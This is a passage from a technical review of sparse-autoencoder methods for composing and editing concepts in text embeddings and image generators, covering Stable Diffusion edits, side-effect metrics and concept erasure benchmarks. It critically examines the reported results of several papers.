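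Mahajan and colleagues call the set of combinations that satisfy this rule the discrete affine hull. They illustrate it with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. If training contains landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, the weights +1, −1 and +1 produce the missing group, waterbirds on land. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible outside the hull.

A model can learn to handle every combination from a small number of examples. With m groups of n options, a well-chosen set of 1 + m(n − 1) combinations is enough, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) note in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. For six groups of four, that is 19 of the 4,096. More are needed if the combinations are chosen at random, but Mahajan and colleagues show that the number still grows almost linearly with the number of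 groups and options when there are many options. The SSAE's 1,500 prompts should therefore be plenty for its short list of concepts, if the prompts are varied and the embeddings are additive.

Mahajan and colleagues add energies rather than assuming that pictures themselves are sums. An energy is a score that is low when a picture fits an attribute, and the total determines how probable the picture is. When they removed one group from the Waterbirds training data, an ordinary classifier's accuracy on its worst test group was 43%, averaged over the choice of group to remove. Their additive method reached 79%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the figures were 39% and 82%. Additive structure can thus help with unseen combinations in real photographs, though these experiments tested only recognition.

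For generation, the closest theory is in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023). An additive decoder splits its latents into blocks, turns each block into an image separately and adds up the images. The team trained one on images of two balls that moved up and down, leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. It could still generate images with both balls high up, while a non-additive decoder could not, although both reconstructed the training images with very little error. On the unseen images, the learned latents matched the balls' true heights with a score of 90 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 74 for the non-additive one.

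Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that separating the concepts is not enough for extrapolation. A decoder might represent each ball perfectly within the training region and still behave arbitrarily outside it, unless its form is restricted, for example by requiring it to be additive.

Their theorem assumes latents that vary continuously over a connected region, so it doesn't cover the SSAE's yes-or-no labels. It is also less relevant to the SSAE because much of it is about recovering the right latents without labels. The SSAE does share the requirement that the true process be additive. In a version of the experiment where the balls could also move sideways, the team discarded every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because a sum of two separate images can't represent this. The SSAE's linear decoder will produce an embedding for any combination of listed concepts, but whether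 that embedding is correct depends on how the text encoder behaves.

### The test on Stable Diffusion 3.5

El Harzli and colleagues generated about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts: blond and brown hair, blue and black eyes, poses such as sitting or riding a horse, objects such as a gun or a coffee, and locations such as a boat or a bar. All the prompts shown in the paper share one template. They used an SSAE with d = 10 and generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

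They then picked prompts describing characters with brown hair and blue eyes, such as a girl riding a horse across a plain with a gun in her hand. They swapped brown hair for blond in each prompt's embedding and generated an image from the result. They inspected more than 50 images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in every one. They also chained edits, in one example removing the gun, inserting a coffee and then swapping the coffee for a Coca-Cola.

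A perfect score on 50 independent images would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. These images share a template, so they provide less evidence than that. El Harzli and colleagues warn that hair colour may be an easy case, because the embedding may represent it in an especially accessible way. The 100% score also covers only the hair colour swap. The paper doesn't report how often the eyes stayed blue, so the success rate for the whole combination is unknown.

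The paper deliberately keeps some concepts from occurring together in the training set, and it tests prompts in "configurations" for which the training set had no character with blond hair and blue eyes. That pair presumably did occur elsewhere in the training set, because another example starts from a prompt for a blond girl with blue eyes in a car, and the paper's edits start from columns of the training matrix.

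The new element was therefore probably the combination of the pair with a particular setting, such as on horseback or on a boat. This is still compositional generalisation, but the easier kind, like predicting the value for the boat after seeing the pair at the bar.

### What the image generator contributes

The combination was new only to the SSAE. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures, and it can draw a blond, blue-eyed girl on a boat when prompted. The SSAE had to produce an embedding close enough to the one for that prompt.

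The template probably made this easier. Hair colour is the second word in the printed prompts, as in "A brune girl with blue eyes", so the fixed vector that the SSAE adds in a swap doesn't have to account for changes in the word's position.

The generator still has to turn the hair colour encoded in the embedding into hair that fits the pose and lighting. It can also mask the SSAE's errors. Suppose that, in the missing-cell example, the generator draws a blue-eyed blonde for any value above 5.5. The additive prediction of 6 would then produce the same picture as the true value of 8, so nobody could detect the interaction from the picture.

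The opposite error is also possible. If the generator is bad at drawing some unusual combination, even a perfectly accurate embedding will produce a bad picture. Giving the generator the equivalent text prompt for comparison would show how well it does with the correct embedding.

### Separating composition from interpolation

A model interpolates when it succeeds on a new case because training included similar cases, such as the same pair of concepts in a different location. To rule this out, researchers would have to exclude every prompt that combines blond hair with blue eyes from training, while still including each concept in other combinations.

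The embeddings should then be compared before any picture is generated. The text encoder is available, so researchers can run it on the withheld prompts and find the true value of every missing cell. Two comparisons would make the SSAE's error meaningful:

- **Error on training combinations:** if the SSAE has learned to compose the concepts, its error on the withheld pair should be about as small.
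- **Distance to the nearest training embedding:** if the SSAE's output is no closer to the true embedding than, say, the embedding for brown hair with blue eyes, it has done no better than copying a neighbour.

Pictures would still matter, since they are what the user wants. The judges should score hair and eyes separately, without knowing whether each picture came from an edited embedding or a written prompt. The test should also cover many pairs, including some that are likely to interact, such as "green" and "house".

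Even in this test, the generator would still have its prior knowledge. Removing that knowledge would require training a generator on data that lacks the combination, which is practical only on a small scale, as in the experiment with the two balls.

### Whether text embeddings add up

In *Embedding Arithmetic*, which aimed to make pictures of professions more diverse, Sambandham and Schön (2026) ran something close to the embedding comparison on another image generator, FLUX. They obtained a vector for "female" by comparing prompts with and without the word, averaged over ten professions, and did the same for "black" and other attributes. They then compared the sum of the "black" and "female" vectors with a vector from prompts containing both words. This is a missing-cell test because it predicts the effect of a pair from the effects of its members.

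The cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was above 0.87 for every combination of race and gender. This is high but still allows a substantial error. At 0.87, the angle between the vectors is about 30 degrees, and the component of the true vector perpendicular to the sum is about half as long as the true vector itself.

This hardly showed in the images. Sambandham and Schön generated 100 images for each condition, and for most identities the share with the intended race and gender differed by less than 3% between the two vectors. "Indian female" was an exception, which they attribute to sparse training data or errors by the image classifier. The small differences elsewhere suggest that generators tolerate considerable errors in an embedding, so images alone are weak evidence that concepts combine by addition.

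FLUX uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and Sambandham and Schön changed only a single summary vector from CLIP. El Harzli and colleagues describe their embeddings as coming from T5, but the reported size of 1.3 million numbers suggests that CLIP's output is included. According to *NumColor* (2026), a method for controlling colours in generated images, the Stable Diffusion 3 family uses up to 256 tokens for T5 and 77 for CLIP. At 4,096 numbers per token, T5 alone would give about 1.05 million numbers. Adding CLIP's tokens, padded to the same width, would give about 1.36 million, which is closer to the reported size. Sambandham and Schön's result is therefore relevant to the SSAE, but it may apply only to the smaller part of the embedding.

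*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) measured additivity in CLIP for scenes with two objects, each with attributes such as colour and shape. Summing one vector per concept explained 83–84% of the variance in the text embeddings, and summing one vector per object, such as "red cube", explained 90–92%. A text encoder with random weights reached 39–56% for concepts and 47–69% for objects, so some of the additivity comes from the encoder's design and the captions' regular structure rather than from what CLIP learned.

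Image encoders are less additive when measured more strictly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on pictures with known attributes. They kept only the part of each embedding relevant to those attributes and rescaled it so that a few strong directions could not dominate. A sum of concept vectors then explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for random baselines. They also trained linear probes on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on another tenth. Models with more additive embeddings recognised the concepts in unseen combinations more accurately.

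Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also give a theoretical reason to expect this link. They assume that every concept has two options, and that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on any suitable subset of combinations work on all of them, with the same predicted probabilities each time. They prove that the embeddings must then be exact sums, and that the direction for changing one concept must be orthogonal to the direction for changing any other.

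The SSAE needs only part of this. For a swap to be accurate, the change from brown to blond must be the same vector in every context, but it need not be orthogonal to the change from a gun to a coffee. Orthogonality helps a classifier recognise one concept without interference from another, but the SSAE adds concepts to an embedding and doesn't have to recognise them.

### Attaching attributes to the right object

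A more basic problem is that an additive code lacks binding, the ability to keep track of which attribute belongs to which object when a picture contains several. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same four concepts, so a sum of concept vectors gives them the same embedding, whichever vectors are chosen.

The 84% figure therefore gives too favourable an impression. When Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's text embeddings, a probe's accuracy at recognising concepts fell from 100% to 6%, but its accuracy at recognising whole objects stayed at 99%. The information about which colour belongs to which shape was in the small part of the embedding that the concept vectors did not explain.

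Editing whole objects worked much better. The team subtracted an object's vector from a caption's embedding and added the vector for the same object with one attribute changed. The result matched the correct new caption 99% of the time. This suggests that the units should be objects together with their attributes, at least when a scene has more than one object.

CLIP does not seem to build its object vectors from concepts in a way that carries over to new objects. Researchers trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of concepts, then tested them on scenes made up of unseen objects. Once the training set covered more than 30% of the objects, the predicted embeddings gave over 80% accuracy for individual concepts. Accuracy for whole objects was much lower and never exceeded 20% with CLIP's image embeddings.

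This is a limitation of CLIP rather than of embeddings in general. Similar models that the team trained from scratch on artificial scenes learned to bind attributes in unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. The successful models' embeddings fitted a formula that both adds and multiplies concept vectors. Unlike sums, products can distinguish a red cube from a red object next to a cube of another color.

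*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP's text and image embeddings each contain binding information that linear probes can read. The failures appeared when CLIP compared text with images, and a linear transformation of the text embeddings reduced them. An image generator reads the text embedding directly, so in principle it has access to the binding information. But generators that rely on CLIP's text encoders still sometimes omit a requested object or give its attributes to another one (*TIE*, 2026).

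El Harzli and colleagues avoid the problem by listing combinations such as "blond hair" as single concepts, rather than listing "blond" and "hair" separately, so the colour is already attached to the hair. This makes the list longer. Ten colours and twenty garments would need 200 entries instead of 30, and a colour and garment that never occurred together would count as a new concept with no block.

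If a prompt described a blond girl and a brown-haired boy, its labels would be "blond hair", "brown hair", "girl" and "boy". A prompt describing a brown-haired girl and a blond boy would have the same labels, so the SSAE would give both prompts the same embedding. The hair-colour test could not reveal this problem because its printed prompts each describe only one person.

### Following two relations in GPT-2

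Answering a two-step question is another form of composition for language models. Yang and colleagues tested AlignSAE on questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" They used 60 people and 20 relations, and divided 8,000 questions equally between training and validation. GPT-2 had to name the mentor first and then the classmate. They trained the SAE with labels for the relation that should be active at each step, using the same kinds of loss as in the biography experiments. The correct slot was the most active 100% of the time at both steps.

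This test of new combinations is weaker than it may appear. Twenty relations form 400 ordered pairs, so the 4,000 training questions average ten per pair. Unless the team withheld some pairs, nearly all of them would have occurred in training. The two relations also come up at different steps, so the SAE never has to represent both in one activation, whereas an SSAE for images has to represent hair, eyes and location at once.

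The team then swapped relations as in the biography experiments, but most of the swaps failed. According to the appendix, AlignSAE succeeded in 7.86% of swaps at its best strength, while an ordinary SAE succeeded in between about 1.5% and 2.7%, depending on the strength. The main text gives AlignSAE's success rate as four times the ordinary SAE's, but the appendix gives it as 2.9 times. The appendix's ratio fits a comparison with the ordinary SAE's best result, and the larger ratio may compare the two at the same strength.

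Picking one of the 60 people at random would succeed about 1.7% of the time, so the ordinary SAE was close to chance. AlignSAE did better than both chance and a linear probe that recognised the relations almost perfectly.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to how GPT-2 computes its answer. The swap changes the activation at one position in one layer, but the second answer depends on information that attention collects from all the earlier words. The question still contains the original relation, so GPT-2 can retrieve it.

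They also tracked the slots during GPT-2's training. GPT-2 did badly on the validation questions for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then improved suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. At the first step, the correct slot was the most active in 38% of cases after 10 epochs and in all cases after 40. Slot accuracy levelled off before answer accuracy rose, so for part of training the relations were easy to read from GPT-2's activations, but it could not yet combine them to answer new questions.

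## Editing images by changing features instead of the prompt

Like the relation swaps in GPT-2, editing an image through features changes numbers inside the model but not the prompt text, so the model may still follow the original prompt. The edit can change the prompt embedding before denoising starts, the denoiser's activations during denoising, or the image embedding in a generator that starts from an image.

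### Editing the prompt embedding

El Harzli and colleagues edit the prompt embedding. In one example, a girl with brown hair stands on a boat holding a gun. One edit replaces the gun with a Coca-Cola. Another changes her hair to blond, and a further edit removes the gun from the blond version. In a second example, which starts with a blond girl holding a gun in the street, they remove the gun, change her hair to brown and then add a coffee.

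Each edit only adds or subtracts concept vectors, so removing the gun and then inserting a coffee gives exactly the same embedding as swapping the two directly. The training prompts may determine the effect of a swap but not of a removal, so a good final picture of the girl with her coffee is little evidence that removal works. The intermediate picture, in which her hand should be empty, tests removal directly.

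El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes change more than the targeted concept, and they do not claim to match the leading image editors. They don't measure the side effects, which could have at least three causes. The SSAE replaces the whole embedding with a reconstruction, so the picture might change even without an edit. The vector for "blond hair" might contain information about other concepts. Or the generator might alter other parts of the picture whenever the prompt changes, in which case even a perfect embedding would have side effects.

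A simple control would separate these causes. The seed, a number, sets the generator's starting noise, so the same seed and the same embedding give the same picture. Researchers could use one seed to make four pictures: from the original prompt, from its unedited reconstruction, from the edited reconstruction, and from a rewritten prompt with "blond" in place of "brune". The difference between the first two pictures would show the effect of reconstruction alone. If the rewritten prompt changed the girl's T-shirt as much as the SSAE edit did, the generator would be the likely cause. If the T-shirt stayed the same, the cause would be the SSAE.

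El Harzli and colleagues do not report how SSAE edits compare with rewriting the prompt, which is the most important control missing from their experiment. The comparison would take almost no work, since every SSAE edit starts from a known prompt and the obvious alternative is to change one word of it.

The edit may also not have covered everything that Stable Diffusion 3.5 receives from the prompt. Judging by its size, the edited embedding probably included the token outputs of both T5 and CLIP. But the model's two CLIP encoders also supply a separate summary vector of 2,048 numbers, and the paper does not say how the experiment handled it.

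If the summary vector still came from the original prompt, it would have still encoded "gun" after the gun was removed. This could have weakened the edits or helped keep the rest of the picture stable. If the vector came from a rewritten prompt, part of each edit was ordinary prompt rewriting. The summary vector's effect could be substantial, because Sambandham and Schön changed the race and gender of people in FLUX pictures by editing only CLIP's summary vector.

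### Adding a phrase to the prompt embedding

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, edit text embeddings with an SAE trained without labels. The user types a phrase for the concept, such as "minimalist". The text encoder turns the phrase into an embedding, and the SAE encodes this as a sparse vector z. If x is the embedding of the main prompt and D is the SAE's decoder matrix, the edited embedding is

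x′ = x + D(λz)

The strength λ usually lies between −1 and 1. With "minimalist", raising λ towards 1 simplifies the picture, and lowering it towards −1 fills it with detail. With "full shot", a close-up of a dog gradually becomes a picture of the whole dog.

The user doesn't have to find a "minimalist" latent, because the method adds every latent that the phrase activates. This makes the method easy to use, but it also makes the SAE less important than it seems. If the SAE's reconstruction of the phrase, Dz + c, were perfect, the edit would add λ times the difference between the phrase's embedding and c. The SAE only removes the parts of the embedding that it fails to reconstruct.

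This may explain a result that Kim and Ghadiyaram find remarkable. They trained their SAE for SDXL Turbo on prompts for inappropriate images, yet it could also add winter weather or dim light. A rough reconstruction of the word "winter" would be enough for this, even without a latent for winter. The paper's main experiments do not include the natural control, which is to add the phrase's embedding without an SAE.

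Kim and Ghadiyaram note that strong edits can affect the identity of objects. When they added "winter" to a picture of a tree with a bench, the style of the bench changed too. They compare these weather edits with Concept Sliders, which trains a small add-on to the generator for each concept, but the comparison consists only of pictures shown side by side.

### Editing the denoiser's activations

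Inside the denoiser, an edit can apply to part of the picture. Surkov and colleagues do this with their unlabelled SAEs for SDXL Turbo, whose activations form a grid of 16 × 16 positions. If h is the update that a transformer block makes at one position, and f is the decoder direction of the chosen feature, the edited update is

h′ = h + af

The strength, a, is zero outside the region the user selects, so a user can add a feature to just one corner of the picture. A negative value subtracts the feature.

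Full SDXL needs an extra adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the model runs once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two results. A feature added to both runs largely disappears from that difference. Surkov and colleagues therefore add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

The benchmark RIEBench measures how well such edits work. Each case has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". The generator makes both pictures from the same noise. A segmentation model finds the two animals, and the benchmark identifies the features that differ most between them. The generator then makes the bunny picture again while some bunny features are subtracted and some pig features are added.

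The benchmark has 296 cases in nine categories, including changes of colour, pose, background and style. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with individual neurons and with a simpler method that transfers the whole difference in activations. For a given amount of change to the picture, the SAE features brought it closer to the new prompt in eight of the nine categories.

Deleting objects was the exception. In a common failure, the object moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing. This is probably the same problem as in GPT-2. The prompt still includes the object, so the denoiser can draw it anywhere the edit doesn't prevent it.

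RIEBench also chooses which features to change by first running the rewritten prompt, which limits it as a model of editing. A user who has to do that already has one version of the edited picture, so the feature edit is useful only if it preserves more of the original than that version does.

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a second picture. The method works with diffusion transformers and describes each SAE feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most. It embeds these patches with the image-text model SigLIP 2 and averages the results. When a user types "red dress", the search returns the feature whose average embedding is closest to that of the text. This can be a feature for dresses in general, so a second version of the search subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and looks for the feature closest to the difference.

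Xu and colleagues tested single features on 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes to colour, material, texture, appearance or shape. They kept the prompt and noise fixed and used a mask to limit each edit to the target object. At best, one feature achieved 86% of the improvement from using the full difference in activations between the original and a picture of the desired result. That figure is generous because it uses the best of several strengths tried for each case. Subtracting the "dress" feature improved the target region on average but did not consistently preserve the rest of the picture.

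A stronger edit isn't always better. Doubling the strength of one feature for a red dress from 0.15 to 0.30 did not improve the dress further but nearly doubled the changes outside it. A mask restricts where the edit enters the network, but attention can then carry its effects to other positions.

### How the denoising step changes the result

The same kind of edit can rearrange a picture, restyle it or do almost nothing, depending on when it is made during image generation. Tinaz and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by making edits at an early, middle or late stage.

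One experiment tested whether editing features could confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture. For a dog, this meant adding the "dog" features to the positions in that quarter and subtracting them everywhere else. The experiment covered ten kinds of object and all four quarters. Another experiment added a feature for a cartoon, painting or beach style to every position. An edit counted as a success if it made the picture more similar to the style, according to CLIP.

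The last column of the table gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Identical pictures score 0.

| Time of edit | Object in chosen quarter | Picture closer to style | Change to picture in style test (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Layout edits worked well only at the start, compared with guessing, which would put the object in the correct quarter of the image 25% of the time. Early style edits changed the picture the most but often missed the intended style because they rearranged the scene instead. By the middle, the objects' positions were fixed. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left at that stage, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book.

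The style figures look high because any increase in similarity counts, however small. The average increase was 0.021 for middle edits and only 0.006 for late ones, which made minor changes to texture.

This order follows from how denoising works. At first the picture is nearly all noise, and the denoiser can determine only large shapes. Later it receives a partly finished picture that already shows those shapes, so an edit to its activations has to counteract what is already there.

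The layout comparison isn't entirely fair, because the strength setting was 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for late ones. Some of the advantage of early edits might come from their greater strength. The style result is more reliable because the strength settings were similar across stages. Tinaz and colleagues also tried a wide range of strengths for the cartoon feature, and none produced a consistent cartoon style at the early stage.

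The choice of block matters similarly in SDXL Turbo, which generates images in very few steps. Surkov and colleagues found that one late block of its U-Net contributed most to changes of colour, material, background and style, while the block before it mattered more for adding, removing or replacing objects.

An SSAE edit changes the prompt embedding for the whole run, including the steps that fix the layout. This may be one reason why changing the hair colour sometimes changes other parts of the image. To protect the layout, a user could start with the original embedding and switch to the edited one partway through. Adding a coffee would instead require the edited embedding in the early steps, because they determine what the girl is holding.

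### Measuring side effects with the Editing Precision Ratio

CASL, a method developed by He and colleagues, finds a concept's latents in a frozen SAE, and its editing stage is called CASL-Steer. To edit a real photograph, they run the denoising process backwards to find noise that would reproduce it, then denoise again with the edit. They also measure side effects.

The paper's main text describes a single edit during denoising, but its appendix describes an edit at every step in the noisier half of the process, about 50 in all. Given the results on timing, this difference could affect how much of the face changes.

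Their measure, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), uses a classifier that gives each photograph a score for every labelled attribute. The target change is the average absolute change in the score for the edited attribute. The side change is the same average over all the other attributes, and

EPR = target change / side change

Suppose an edit raises a photograph's smile score from −2.0 to 2.5, a change of 4.5. The scores for "male", "young" and "blond hair" change by 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, an average side change of 1.0. The EPR is 4.5 divided by 1.0, or 4.5. The formula also adds a tiny constant to the side change to avoid division by zero.

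The average can hide a serious side effect. The face photographs come from CelebA-HQ, which has 40 labelled attributes, so the side change is an average over the other 39. If an edit changed "male" by as much as "smiling" and left the other 38 alone, its EPR would be 39, although it might have turned a woman into a man. The measure also counts some necessary changes as errors. For example, a convincing smile may well affect two other attributes, "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". Changes to the background hardly count, because few of the labels describe it.

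He and colleagues tested CASL-Steer on 32 photographs for each of five attributes, editing only the top latent, and compared it with five existing methods. The table also gives the CLIP-Score, which measures how well the edited picture matches a description of the attribute. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Attribute | EPR, CASL-Steer | EPR, best rival | CLIP-Score, CASL-Steer | CLIP-Score, best rival |
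|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.465 ± 2.319 | 3.359 ± 2.064 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| Big nose | 1.060 ± 0.608 | 1.035 ± 0.775 | 0.159 | 0.200 |
| Young | 1.817 ± 1.117 | 1.685 ± 1.220 | 0.206 | 0.211 |
| Beard | 2.161 ± 1.080 | 2.059 ± 1.541 | 0.211 | 0.206 |
| Blond hair | 1.386 ± 1.213 | 1.302 ± 1.014 | 0.170 | 0.186 |

CASL-Steer has the highest EPR for every attribute, but the spreads are wide. If the spreads are standard deviations across the photographs, and the two sets of scores are independent, its lead for smiling is about two standard errors. Each of the other four leads is less than half a standard error, which is too small to be good evidence of a difference.

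Even CASL-Steer's lead for smiling depends on the classifier. He and colleagues repeated the measurement with four classifiers, and CASL-Steer came first for smiling only with the one used for the main results. With the other three, SwiftEdit, a fast text-guided editor, scored higher. They recommend treating the EPR as a relative measure within a single classifier, but the ranking of the methods also changed between classifiers.

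For every attribute except beards, another method has a higher CLIP-Score than CASL-Steer. CASL-Steer's edits therefore tend to be weaker, which also makes it easier to preserve the rest of the face. This is clearest for the "big nose" edit. Compared with reconstructing the photographs without any edit, it raised LPIPS only from 0.169 to 0.191 and CLIP-Score only from 0.140 to 0.159.

The methods also used different generators. CASL-Steer used a model trained on faces, whereas Concept Sliders and MasaCtrl, another competing method, used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of the differences in their results may come from the generators rather than the editing methods.

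### Why editing more latents lowers precision

He and colleagues found that the EPR fell as they edited more latents for a smile. With one latent, increasing the edit strength raised the target and side changes in about the same proportion, so the ratio stayed nearly constant. With several latents, the ratio fell as the strength increased.

They attribute this to extra meanings that the additional latents introduce. Suppose the best latent changes the smile score by 4 and the other scores by an average of 1, giving an EPR of 4. If the next latent adds 2 to the target change and 1 to the side change, the combined EPR is 6/2, or 3. Any latent with a worse ratio than the ones before it lowers the combined EPR, unless its side effects cancel theirs.

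The opposite was true for detecting smiles, which worked far better with 16 latents than with one. A classifier can weight each latent separately, so that unrelated information in one offsets that in another. But CASL-Steer applies the same strength to all the selected latents, and everything in their edit directions affects the image.

Part of the decline may come from stronger edits. In one test, He and colleagues kept the strength fixed while adding latents, so the total change to the activation probably grew. Once a face has a broad smile, its smile score may not rise much further, but its other scores can keep changing. They could rule this out by lowering the strength as they add latents, so that every version produces the same increase in smiling.

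### Editing the image embedding

The third place to make an edit is the CLIP image embedding that UnCLIP works from. Surkov and colleagues report that Gytis Daujotas had already used an unlabelled SAE on CLIP embeddings to control a similar generator, Kandinsky. Because the embedding represents the whole picture, editing it does not give the control over individual positions that a U-Net's grid allows.

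Kulkarni and colleagues tested their CB-SAE, which replaces weak latents with labelled ones, on UnCLIP, using the same two steering settings as for LLaVA. With all other latents set to zero, the average steering score rose from 0.642 for the ordinary SAE to 0.659 for the CB-SAE. With the other latents set to their values for a white picture, it rose from 0.654 to 0.664. These gains of about 2.6% and 1.5% are much smaller than those for LLaVA-1.5.

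The score compares the generated picture with the 16 photographs that activate the latent most, using DINOv2 embeddings. Kulkarni and colleagues chose this because UnCLIP sometimes produces noisy pictures, which a model that compares pictures with text can't score properly. But the score doesn't measure whether the picture shows the named concept. If the photographs that activated a "wedding" latent most were all of flowers, the latent would score well by producing flowers.

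The experiment also starts from a blank, so there is no original to preserve. It tests whether a latent can produce a recognisable picture, which is easier than changing one thing in an existing picture. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the labelled latents gave cleaner pictures than the ordinary SAE latents, which often gave noisy ones. They also show some failures for both kinds of latent.

### Feature edits, rewritten prompts and instruction-based editors

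In late 2026, rewriting the prompt and generating again with the same seed is an easier way to change a picture than changing features. So is giving the picture to an instruction-based editor with a request such as "make her hair blond". FLUX.2 klein, a 2026 model with downloadable weights, can edit pictures from such requests.

| | Feature edit | Rewritten prompt | Instruction-based editor |
|---|---|---|---|
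| Graded strength | Scale the feature up or down | Mostly through wording | Mostly through wording |
| Preserving the rest | Varies with feature, strength and timing | Same seed helps but guarantees nothing | Built to start from the existing picture |
| Range of concepts | Listed concepts, or those the SAE found | Anything the text encoder can represent | Anything an instruction can describe |
| Access needed | The generator's embeddings or activations | The prompt and, ideally, the seed | The picture |
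| Cost to the user | Training an SAE, then little per picture | One new picture | One run of the editor |

The clearest advantage of editing features is control over how strong an edit is. A user can set a feature's strength to any number, whereas a change like "slightly more blond" is hard to control in words. El Harzli and colleagues show only complete swaps, removals and insertions, but a user could scale an SSAE's concept vectors in the same way. Graded control doesn't require an SAE, however. A user with access to the prompt embedding could encode both the original and the rewritten prompt, then move gradually from one embedding to the other. Concept Sliders also provide it.

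Setup takes modest time and effort for researchers, but a lot for someone with a single picture to edit. The SSAE needs a list of concepts and labelled prompts, though it trains quickly. CASL needs about six hours of SAE training on one GPU, then a few minutes per concept. After training, edits take little extra time. Kim and Ghadiyaram measured 3.16 seconds per picture with their method and 3.02 without it.

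Access is a bigger obstacle, because most people use image generators through a website or an app that accepts text and pictures but doesn't let them change activations. The SSAE also cannot edit a photograph that did not come from a prompt. CASL-Steer can edit photographs, but reconstructing them causes some changes even before any edit.

Few studies make the comparisons that would matter to a user. RIEBench compares SAE features with neurons and whole activations, and He and colleagues compare CASL-Steer with five editors, none of which takes instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues compare the CB-SAE only with an ordinary SAE, and El Harzli and colleagues don't compare their SSAE with any other editing method. *Wizmos* (2026), a paper on controlling image attributes, does report results for the FLUX.2 klein editor alongside attribute controls, which shows that such comparisons are practical.

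A useful test would compare the SSAE, prompt rewriting and an instruction-based editor on the same starting pictures and requests. It would adjust each method until the target changed by the same amount, then compare how much everything else changed. Without this adjustment, a weak edit can look precise because it changes very little. Until someone runs such a test, there is no good evidence that a supervised SAE edits pictures better than changing a word in the prompt.

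## Removing concepts from an image generator

A company that wants its image generator never to draw a certain cartoon character needs the removal to work on other people's prompts, including those that name the character. Researchers call this concept erasure, or unlearning. It is harder than removing a gun from one picture, where the person editing can look at the result and try again. Concept erasure has a standard benchmark, so researchers can compare methods more closely than in other kinds of feature editing.

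### The erasure rule

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, devised the rule that SAEmnesia also uses. The SAE encodes the activation of each patch after one cross-attention block of the U-Net, at every denoising step. Let z be the value of the concept's latent for one patch. Let m be the latent's average at that step over a validation set covering many concepts, and m(c) its average over only the examples with concept c. The edited value is

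z′ = γ × m(c) × z, if z > m

z′ = z, otherwise

where the multiplier γ is negative. The decoder turns the edited code back into an activation, and denoising continues. The generator's weights don't change.

For "flowers", Cassano and colleagues set γ to −5. Suppose the average m is 0.1 and m(c) is 0.5. A patch of petals with z = 0.6 gets the new value −5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −1.5, so the decoder subtracts 1.5 times the "flowers" direction instead of adding 0.6 times it. A patch of sky with z = 0.05 is below m and stays the same. But a patch of grass with z = 0.2 is above m, so its value changes to −0.5 even though it contains no flowers. This threshold is low because most of the validation examples contain no flowers.

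Setting z to zero would only cancel this latent's own contribution, and the prompt, other latents and other blocks could still supply flowers.

Both papers describe m(c) as normalising the multiplier, but the formula multiplies by it. If a latent's values were twice as large, m(c) and z would both double, and the edited value would be four times as large. This makes multipliers hard to compare. SAEmnesia's multipliers average −6.6 over the 20 objects, against −21.25 for SAeUron's. Cassano and colleagues call the SAEmnesia multipliers more conservative, but the edits could be just as strong if the supervised latents have larger values.

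### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Earlier studies of erasure tested a few hand-picked targets and often didn't measure the damage to everything else. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *UnlearnCanvas*. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as bears and sandwiches, and used a commercial service to redraw each in 60 artistic styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained classifiers to recognise the object and the style.

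Redrawn photographs have more consistent styles than real paintings. When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on paintings from WikiArt, it recognised the style of only about 57% of generated pictures, compared with 98% on their own dataset of redrawn photographs.

The SAE studies use 50 of the styles. Each test prompt names one object and one style, and erasing an object gives three scores:

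- **Target gone:** the share of pictures from prompts naming the target that the classifier does not recognise as the target.
- **Other objects survive:** the share of pictures of the other 19 objects that the classifier still recognises.
- **Styles survive:** the share of pictures in which the classifier recognises the requested style.

Most papers average the three scores. The average can make a method look better than it is, since a generator with nothing removed would score about 0%, 100% and 100%, an average of 67%.

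### Results for single objects

The table shows the results Cassano and colleagues report for two SAE methods and two methods that change the generator's weights. SalUn retrains only the weights most relevant to the target, and UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly.

| Method | Changes weights | Target gone | Other objects survive | Styles survive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
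| SAeUron | No | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAEmnesia | No | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
| SalUn | Yes | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |
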